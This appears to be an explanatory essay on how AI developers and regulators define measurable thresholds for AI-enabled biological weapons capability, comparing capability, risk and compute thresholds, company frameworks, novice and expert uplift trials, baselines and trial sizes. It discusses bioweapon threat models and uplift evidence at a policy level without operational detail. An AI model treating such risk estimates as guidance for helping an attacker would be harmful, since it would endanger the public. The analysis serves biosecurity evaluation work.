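# How to Define a Measurable Threshold for AI-Enabled Biological Capability

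## Thresholds set on capability and thresholds set on risk

An AI system that can explain a biology paper, or help a student work out why an experiment failed, could give the same help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable systems, and several governments, have therefore tried to define in advance a threshold at which such help becomes serious enough to call for action. At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the promise left the companies free to define these thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors. Most of the disagreement since then has been about which of these to use.

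When a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to run further tests, add safeguards such as filters on the model's answers, or halt training or release until those steps are complete. Thresholds are set before testing partly because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable.

Three terms recur in almost every definition. Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do with an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. The baseline is the set of tools and information that people are assumed to have without the system. A test without a baseline shows very little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) describes an early study in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather information about dangerous pathogens. The study did not compare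 them with students who had only the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots had added. A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. For example, one threat model might involve a lone graduate with some savings, and another a state laboratory with dozens of specialists. A chatbot might help the graduate a great deal and the laboratory hardly at all.

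### Four places to draw the line

The most widely used classification, from the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, distinguishes four kinds of threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Kind | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, or help someone do, that matters for a biological attack | Whether anyone would try, and what else stands in their way |
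| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | Little in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the figures reliably |
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation that went into training the model | What the model learned from it |
| Outcome-based threshold | Whether the model would let an actor complete a specified harmful scenario | Scenarios that nobody thought to write down |

The boundary between capability thresholds and outcome-based ones is blurry. The Frontier Model Forum finds slight variations on a single idea in its members' policies: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. It calls this a "capability or outcome-based threshold" without choosing between the two. They differ mostly in where the tester starts, which is a list of worrying skills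 for a capability threshold and an account of an attack for an outcome-based one. In the second case, the tester asks how far the model would carry the attacker through the attack. The Forum's earlier and more general brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explains that this approach is attractive because the same biological skills serve medicine and weapons alike, whereas a harmful scenario is harmful whatever the model's other uses. However, somebody has to write enough realistic scenarios.

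Compute is the easiest of the four to measure and the least directly tied to harm. The best-known biological example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of their safety tests, including any on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to acquire biological weapons. The order did not forbid such models. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it on 20 January 2025.

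The lower threshold reflected a sensible worry that a biological AI model might be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be harmless, but a count of operations doesn't measure what a model is useful for. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred such models by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the biological threshold sixfold. It also reports that the top models of that type, which learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times the training compute of specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties of a protein. A single threshold for all biological models will therefore tend to catch the first type sooner, regardless of which type would be more useful to an attacker. Better training methods also let developers reach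 the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would keep compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

### What capability leaves out

That leaves capability and risk as the serious candidates for defining the threshold. Capability is the more practical choice because a developer can test a model before deciding whether to release it. The developer can give the model questions that experts find difficult, or compare people who have the model with people who do not. The results will have errors, but they concern a model that the tester has access to. Estimating risk requires facts that no single party holds. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile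 groups and on society's vulnerabilities.

There is also very little history from which to estimate the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. By contrast, American aviation rules can limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, because engineers have long records and understand how aircraft fail. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to push its estimate down, which is easy to do when the estimate is based mostly on judgement.

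The argument for risk thresholds is that people want to prevent harm, and capability is only one of its causes. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get materials and laboratory space, and how well safeguards and public health work. Peppin and colleagues make this case for biology, citing estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They argue that analysts should study the whole chain from intention to release instead of testing only a model's knowledge. Their finding that chatbots added little to an internet search concerns models that are now well out of date, but their argument for studying the whole chain doesn't depend on that finding.

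A risk threshold also gives different dangers a common unit. A company might set one capability threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks, at levels that sound equally alarming, without noticing that one allows far more expected harm than the other.

A small calculation shows how far capability and risk can come apart. The numbers are invented.

Expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of success × deaths per success

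Suppose there is one attempted biological attack a year, a successful attack kills a million people, and an AI system raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Expected deaths rise by 10,000 a year, from 10,000 to 20,000. If there were instead one attempt a century, with everything else unchanged, expected deaths would rise by only 100 a year. The gain in capability is the same in both cases, and so is any test result that measures it, but the added risk differs by a factor of 100.

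A defender of capability thresholds can accept all of this and ask where the number of attempts is supposed to come from.

### From a test result to expected deaths

The most detailed public attempt at an answer is Righetti's (2025) *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, where Koessler and colleagues also work. It covers one threat model, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It excludes larger groups, states and other biological agents, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

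The model multiplies six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also manage it in the real world, where they must obtain materials and avoid detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

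Righetti estimates the early inputs separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. The values come from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, interviews and forecasting surveys.

Righetti then supposes that a future AI system crosses two capability thresholds. In a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher among those with access to the system. A panel of judges also rates the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the number of people able to make such a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from this source from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000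 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach roughly 50,000.

The report concludes that crossing the first two thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and would justify targeted safeguards. It cautions against overreacting, since other public health problems kill a similar or larger number of people.

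These figures have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic after the two thresholds runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the interval for deaths runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. The headline death figures are also medians from many simulations. Because the range is so lopsided, the mean would be higher, which matters when comparing the estimate with a limit on expected deaths.

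Righetti considers the evidence weakest for two inputs. The first is how many people would try. Past cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest a yearly rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates. The rate of known plots against American presidents, another comparison Righetti uses, is ten times that, and some forecasters in the surveys gave figures thousands of times higher. The second is whether the viruses that such an attacker could make would spread at all. Survey respondents were split, with one group confident and the other doubtful. Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, so outsiders can't fully check it.

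The first of these weak points affects the estimate more than the headline suggests. Righetti assumes that more people would try if AI made success more likely, and so doubles the rate of attempts among everyone without a doctorate. If that rate is held constant and the other inputs are kept at their central values, about half of the increase in risk disappears. The assumption is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill could confirm or refute this half of the increase, because it depends on people's motives.

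Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% for the yearly chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. The experts alone also estimated a much smaller effect on deaths, with a median that rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The spread of the answers may be the most useful result, because it shows that estimates become less certain as they get closer to the harm people care about. The answers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of potential actors, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

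### Using risk to place the capability line

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept. It then maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm, as Righetti does for one route, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would pass that limit, given the safeguards in place. After that, the company tests its models against the capability threshold and doesn't have to estimate deaths again before every release. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to help decide which safety measures to require.

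This procedure does not remove the uncertainty. In the invented example, if a government will accept at most 1,000 additional expected deaths a year, the capability threshold has to be set where AI raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points if there is one attempt a year, but can be set at 10 percentage points if there is one attempt a century. Uncertainty about the number of attempts therefore carries over fully to the threshold. Righetti's figures, which are less artificial, show the same effect. A government with a limit of 5,000 additional deaths would find a threshold of a ten-point rise in the trial far too permissive on Righetti's estimate, but acceptable on the medians of the six experts.

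For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of a capability threshold but not settle it. The choice would also draw on expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as keeping several independent layers of protection. This compromise still seems worthwhile, because the guesswork happens when no particular product is waiting for approval, and other people can dispute the guesses. The threshold would need revising whenever the estimates behind it changed, for instance if intelligence agencies saw more interest in biological attacks, or if suppliers of genetic material began to screen their customers better.

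It also leaves open how much risk to accept, a choice that Koessler and colleagues think regulators can make most legitimately. Other industries offer little guidance because their standards vary so widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators tolerate ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

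## Whether the threshold should concern novices or experts

A capability threshold has to specify who is using the model, because an answer that is new to an undergraduate may be obvious to a virologist. It also has to specify what that person would do with the help. Companies mostly distinguish between known threats, which are existing biological agents, and novel ones, which an attacker would have to design or substantially alter.

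The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief compares how six companies word their thresholds. All six have a threshold for people with little expertise or few resources, but only Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI add one for people who are already skilled, and they differ on who those people are. Microsoft and OpenAI describe an individual expert, whereas Anthropic at that time described a state weapons programme. The Forum therefore reports full consensus only on low-skilled actors. This consensus also has a practical basis, since a chatbot supplies the specialised knowledge, instructions and troubleshooting that a novice lacks and an expert largely has. Novices are also easier to study because beginners are fairly alike, whereas two people with biology doctorates may have very different skills.

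Four of the companies have since restated their thresholds, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table below summarises these, with the May 2025 wording for Amazon and Microsoft. Several thresholds also cover chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

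| Company | Help for people with less skill or money | Help for experts or strong teams |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon | No threshold |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds could make or obtain a non-novel weapon and deploy it | A well-resourced team could develop a novel weapon without a scarce specialist |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources could cause additional harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |
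| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill could gain known, medium-impact weapons | Skilled groups could make high-impact weapons, either equivalent to known agents or with novel capabilities |
| Microsoft | Someone with medium skill (high risk) or low skill (critical risk) could develop and deliver a known threat | An expert could develop a novel threat (high risk) or a highly dangerous novel one (critical risk) |
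| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background could create a known threat | An expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could produce a threat without human help |

Under Microsoft's wording, the level rises as the person becomes less skilled or the threat becomes more novel and dangerous, so helping a beginner with a known agent ranks equally with helping an expert design a highly dangerous new one. An early version of OpenAI's policy, which Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues quote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), also put both in the critical category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts help for novices one level lower, at "High", and the company's newer framework keeps that order. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, while at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified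 adequate safeguards. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents, and Critical with a new threat that could kill millions.

Meta counts a model as high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of Meta's scenarios, whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Google describes attackers by their resources instead of their skill, so its threshold covers some experts, such as a virologist with modest savings and no backers. Google does not specify how much money "medium" resources means.

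### The revision of Anthropic's upper threshold

Help for experts is harder to define, as the history of one threshold shows. Anthropic added a second weapons threshold to its policy in March 2025, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). A model would cross it by substantially improving what "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams could do, for instance by designing novel weapons, speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy "to better track the threat model of concern".

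Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, asks whether a model can take the place of scarce human experts. The model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes give these terms some content:

- The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.
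- The specialists might number in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" might mean a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.
- Catastrophic harm means, in particular, consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

The new wording no longer requires the attacker to be a state, and a wealthy private group could raise the budget. Under the 2025 wording, a model could have crossed the threshold by making an existing programme much faster, but now it must supply expertise that the team lacked. A model that is excellent at design but cannot help with the later stages would also fall short.

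Anthropic has in effect replaced the question of how much uplift a model provides with a comparison between the model and a person. That comparison is easier to picture and perhaps to test, since a company could give the same harmless problems to a team with the model and a team with a specialist. But if there are only 300 such specialists, a study that needed 30 would have to recruit a tenth of the field.

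Applying the definition still requires much judgement. Three of the footnotes give examples rather than limits, so an assessor could choose a richer team or a larger pool of specialists. With a larger pool, a model has to match less exceptional skill. The definition doesn't specify how closely a model must match a specialist to "functionally substitute" for one, or whether the comparison with COVID-19 refers to deaths, economic damage or both. It also presupposes that expertise is the main obstacle to novel weapons.

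The lower threshold has become less specific. The May 2025 wording specified attackers with funding and up to a year to work, and a baseline of people using the online resources available in 2023. The July 2026 wording keeps the basic technical background and the potential for catastrophic damage, but omits the funding, the time limit and the 2023 baseline.

### Numbers and timing

Critics of novice thresholds argue that experts benefit first. An expert knows which questions to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly everything, including noticing mistakes. Meta's examples of the abilities a model would need give this argument some support. For unskilled groups, Meta lists doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain it to lay people. For one of the scenarios with skilled attackers,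 it lists the specialist knowledge but not the ability to explain it.

On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed will already have been helping more capable people for some time. Past attackers also tended to have training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior government biodefence researcher.

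The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they had the means. A country of 300 million would then contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 people with biology doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

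Whether a 1,500-fold advantage is a high bar for experts depends on how often novices succeed. If an expert succeeds 15% of the time, the groups pose equal risk when a novice succeeds 0.01% of the time, which is believable for someone working alone from library books. But once a novice's chance passes about 0.07%, no expert can be 1,500 times as likely to succeed, because the expert's probability would have to exceed 100%. The calculation therefore supports focusing on experts while novices have almost no chance of success, and on novices as soon as AI gives them even a small chance.

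The figure of 1,500 is rough. It is based on counting almost everyone as a novice, whereas companies often use the word for people with some technical training. With Righetti's figures of 20 million graduates and 150,000 holders of doctorates, the ratio falls to about 130. The figure of 1,500 also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack. If experts were ten times as likely, it would fall to 150, and if their weapons also killed ten times as many people, it would fall to 15. Nobody has good evidence for either adjustment. Experts may even be less inclined to attack, since their long training and secure careers give them more to lose. Two historical cases can't settle this, partly because novices who fail early leave little evidence.

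A threshold also concerns the risk that a model adds, which depends on how much it raises each group's chance of success. An expert who can already produce a known agent gains little from a chatbot, which is a reason to base the threshold for known threats on novices. For novel threats, a novice probably has almost no chance even with help, so experts matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted roughly this pairing.

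The point about timing still holds, because it concerns how early a company would notice the danger, not which group adds more of it in the end. The frameworks contain little about the many people between novice and world-leading specialist who have partial training but are stuck on a particular step. OpenAI puts "minor uplift" for experts in its lowest tier, alongside models that offer little more than a search engine. Microsoft rated giving an expert some help with a known threat as only a medium risk. Yet NTI's *Risky Business* notes that OpenAI has named both "expert enhancement" and "novice uplift" as ways for people to misuse one of its products. Google added an earlier level in 2026, but defined it by smaller harm and kept the same kind of attacker.

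A binding threshold for ordinary experts, though, would restrict models that are valuable to medicine because they help trained biologists solve laboratory problems. Most capable models would probably cross such a threshold immediately. It seems more sensible to measure help for experts routinely and treat a rise as a reason to test sooner how much the model helps novices.

### How much hands-on skill protects

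How long the gap is between AI helping experts and AI helping novices depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. If laboratory work relies heavily on it, a chatbot will mostly help people who already have it. Sceptics have long doubted that AI could do much for people without training. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would give an unskilled actor dramatic capabilities.

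Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. They identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb and on past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They then questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about producing live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and recommend new benchmarks covering all of these elements.

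The main objection is that a dialogue can show that instructions are accurate, but not that a novice could carry them out. The bomb-maker is also a single success, so we can infer little from it about how many others tried and failed, and success at making an explosive may not predict success at growing a virus in living cells. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a novice who has the information may still be held back by the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with chatbots did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than beginners without them.

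Even so, Brent and McKelvey give good reason not to treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier. A chatbot can explain some of what a textbook leaves out, and it can respond when a user describes what went wrong. The models they questioned are also about two years old, and newer models are considerably more capable. If Brent and McKelvey are right, AI will be able to help novices soon after it can help experts, so it will matter less that a novice threshold is reached later.

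### Biological AI models

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models, which can give users explanations and advice, from biological design tools, which generate or alter things such as proteins. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the same division and warns that language models could soon lower the barriers for novices, while design tools could help people develop more harmful or even novel pathogens.

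Thresholds worded in terms of uplift are poorly suited to biological design tools. These tools take in and return biological data, so a trial with novices would mostly measure whether they could operate the software. A trial with experts would be more relevant, but testing a design usually requires making it, and making a dangerous one risks an accident. Pannu and colleagues report that most existing tests are designed for language models, and that testers can't question a biological model in the same way. The evaluation of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reused an existing benchmark for measuring performance on proteins.

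Their alternative is a list of capabilities defined without reference to the user. It starts from scientists' and American officials' existing categories of hazardous laboratory research and gives examples of corresponding AI capabilities for each. They give priority to capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something that spreads and could cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. When the paper appeared in 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the examples, which concerned viral variants that evade immunity.

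Pannu and colleagues advise against basing the tests on the lists of dangerous pathogens that governments use to control access to those organisms. A list gives a clear rule, but modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, and a list can make people less watchful about whatever it omits.

A developer can use a list of capabilities to decide what to look for, but not to decide how much is too much. Pannu and colleagues describe the capabilities on their list as generic, and want governments and developers to turn them into standard tests with thresholds set in advance. They also want harmless substitutes for the riskiest experiments, so that testers can check a model's designs without creating the hazard. A list that doesn't specify the user also doesn't distinguish a tool that any student could exploit from one that only a few laboratories could.

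RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) covers the use of AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses, and rates both the modification and the actor who would attempt it. An assessor can then distinguish a grave modification that only a state laboratory could make from a milder one that a student could make, much as in Microsoft's grid. Any overall ranking will depend on how the assessor weighs the two ratings. RAND has also rated the tools themselves. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index, produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red".

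Ratings of how much expertise a tool requires may go out of date quickly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, from August 2026, reports that a RAND team is studying how AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, could lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons. That same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in drug development. Once an agent can operate a design tool for its user, a novice may be able to use a tool that previously required an expert, even if the tool hasn't changed. An assessor would then need to score the agent and the tool together, and rescore them whenever a better agent appeared.

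## How much help counts as significant, and how it is measured

A company also has to decide how much a model may improve the abilities of the people it is worried about. Anthropic's lower threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to "meaningful" assistance, and Amazon's to "material" uplift. None of the three companies quantifies its term, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

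The tests that inform the judgement do use numbers. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it is above 0.80 on its long virology planning tasks, or if it matches the experts' average of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems. Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two planning tasks and 0.58 on the test. Even so, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross the lower threshold.

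The upper threshold is equally unsettled. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the documents Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed this threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher score would have counted as crossing it.

### Four ways to put a number on help

A company could express uplift as a ratio of success rates, a difference in percentage points, time saved or the number of steps completed. The largest laboratory trial so far allows a comparison of all four.

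For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group received technical instruction.

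| Measure | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 for completing all three core tasks (4 of 77 people against 5 of 76) |
| Percentage points | 1.4 points lower for the core tasks, but 13.5 points higher for one of them, growing cells |
| Time | Success at growing cells came about six days sooner |
| Steps | A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked |

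Uplift appeared in almost all the steps but not in the core tasks, where the difference was far from statistically significant. The gain in growing cells narrowly missed significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Each measure can mislead. A rise from one success in a million to ten in a million is a tenfold uplift, but almost no additional people become capable. Percentage points better reflect how many people become capable, so they fit most easily into an estimate of expected harm. Steps are easier to observe than final success, but a person who completes nine of ten steps has not succeeded.

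Time saved can also grow while the work stays poor. In an exercise that Mowshowitz describes, teams with Mythos 5.2 had 16 hours to write research plans on harmless subjects. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. No team did the work without AI, so the time estimates rely on the graders' judgement.

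### Fixed and moving baselines

All of these measures depend on the baseline, which is what the tester assumes people have without the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the baseline at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023 until it dropped the date from its lower threshold. Amazon's baseline changes over time because it includes whatever research and tools are public when the company tests a model.

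Suppose that 2% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 8% could with today's public AI, and 10% could with a new model. The new model's uplift would be fivefold (8 percentage points) over the 2021 tools, but 1.25-fold (2 percentage points) over today's public AI. If "significant" meant a doubling, the model would be well over the threshold on the 2021 baseline and well under it on the current one.

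The main argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one lets risk build up unnoticed. If ten models in a row each raised success by a factor of 1.25, the rate would climb from 2% to almost 19%, though no single release would have doubled it. With a moving baseline, one developer's careless release of a dangerous model that anyone can download also shrinks every other developer's measured uplift.

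The case for a moving baseline is that it measures what a decision would change. In the example, withholding the new model would keep the success rate at 8%; it would not return it to the 2% of 2021. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as AI improves, because even mediocre models soon exceed it. Researchers also cannot fully reconstruct a past baseline. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, but their control group still had the websites and videos of 2025, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

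A fixed baseline seems reasonable for deciding whether a level of ability needs safeguards, and a moving one for judging what a particular release would add. Public chatbots that could help an attacker but usually refuse belong in a baseline only to the extent that people can get around the refusals.

### Why the trials disagree

Novices gained much more from AI in a trial done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each, either with AI or without it. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the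 study, Claude Opus 4.

Novices averaged about 5% accuracy with the internet alone and 17% with AI, an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

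AI made no clear difference on one virology design task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. If so, what a control group is given to read matters as much to the measurement as how recent its tools are.

Anthropic's 2025 trial also tested planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

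A chatbot's inability to supply manual skill is probably only part of the reason for the weaker laboratory result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one of the core tasks in Hong's trial for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. Participants had to choose materials and a method before they did any practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded at the task, which suggests that most of them failed during the practical work.

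Rodriguez and colleagues then read the laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several materials and used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% the original figures implied. This is an upper estimate, because the participants who chose well may also have had better manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 avoid several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find more uplift.

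The computer and laboratory results may also be more compatible than they look. Suppose AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 5% to 17%, and one person in ten with a sound plan can carry it out. Overall success then rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 1.2, and researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to detect it reliably.

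Almost all the evidence on experts comes from planning exercises, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of experts using AI. Anthropic has given PhD-level biologists a virology planning task. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 where the model worked as an agent. People who had the model's help still made an average of 4.3 critical errors each, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, so a plan can score much higher and still fail.

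For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. In its decision about the upper threshold, Anthropic pointed to weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and did not rely on a particular rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives largely the same reasons.

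### The size of trial that a number requires

If a threshold included a number, a company would have to measure uplift precisely enough to know which side of it a model was on. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each:

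n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. To distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, a study would need about 430 people per group, or 860 in all, according to the formula. If each of them attended as many sessions as Hong and colleagues scheduled, they would spend a total of about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. The models would probably be out of date before the results appeared, since OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of Hong's study.

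The choice of baseline also affects the size of the trial. In the invented example, a trial would need about 135 people per group to distinguish 10% from the 2021 baseline of 2%, but about 3,200 per group to distinguish it from today's baseline of 8%. A company that promised to measure uplift against a moving baseline would often be unable to keep that promise.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, which about 75 people per group would have been enough to tell apart. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

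To show that a model is below a threshold, a trial has to rule out uplift as large as the threshold. Whether it can do so depends partly on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. On the core tasks, the 95% interval for Hong's ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate. The same counts give a rough interval for the difference, from ten percentage points below the internet group to seven points above it, which is evidence against the ten-point rise that Righetti used as a threshold. These findings apply only to the models of mid-2025, and to easier tasks than Righetti had in mind.

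Researchers can learn more from small groups by grading work on a scale or counting completed steps, as most of the planning trials do. A threshold in those units would be cheaper to test, but researchers would first have to show that a given score or number of steps predicts success at the whole task.

### What benchmarks add

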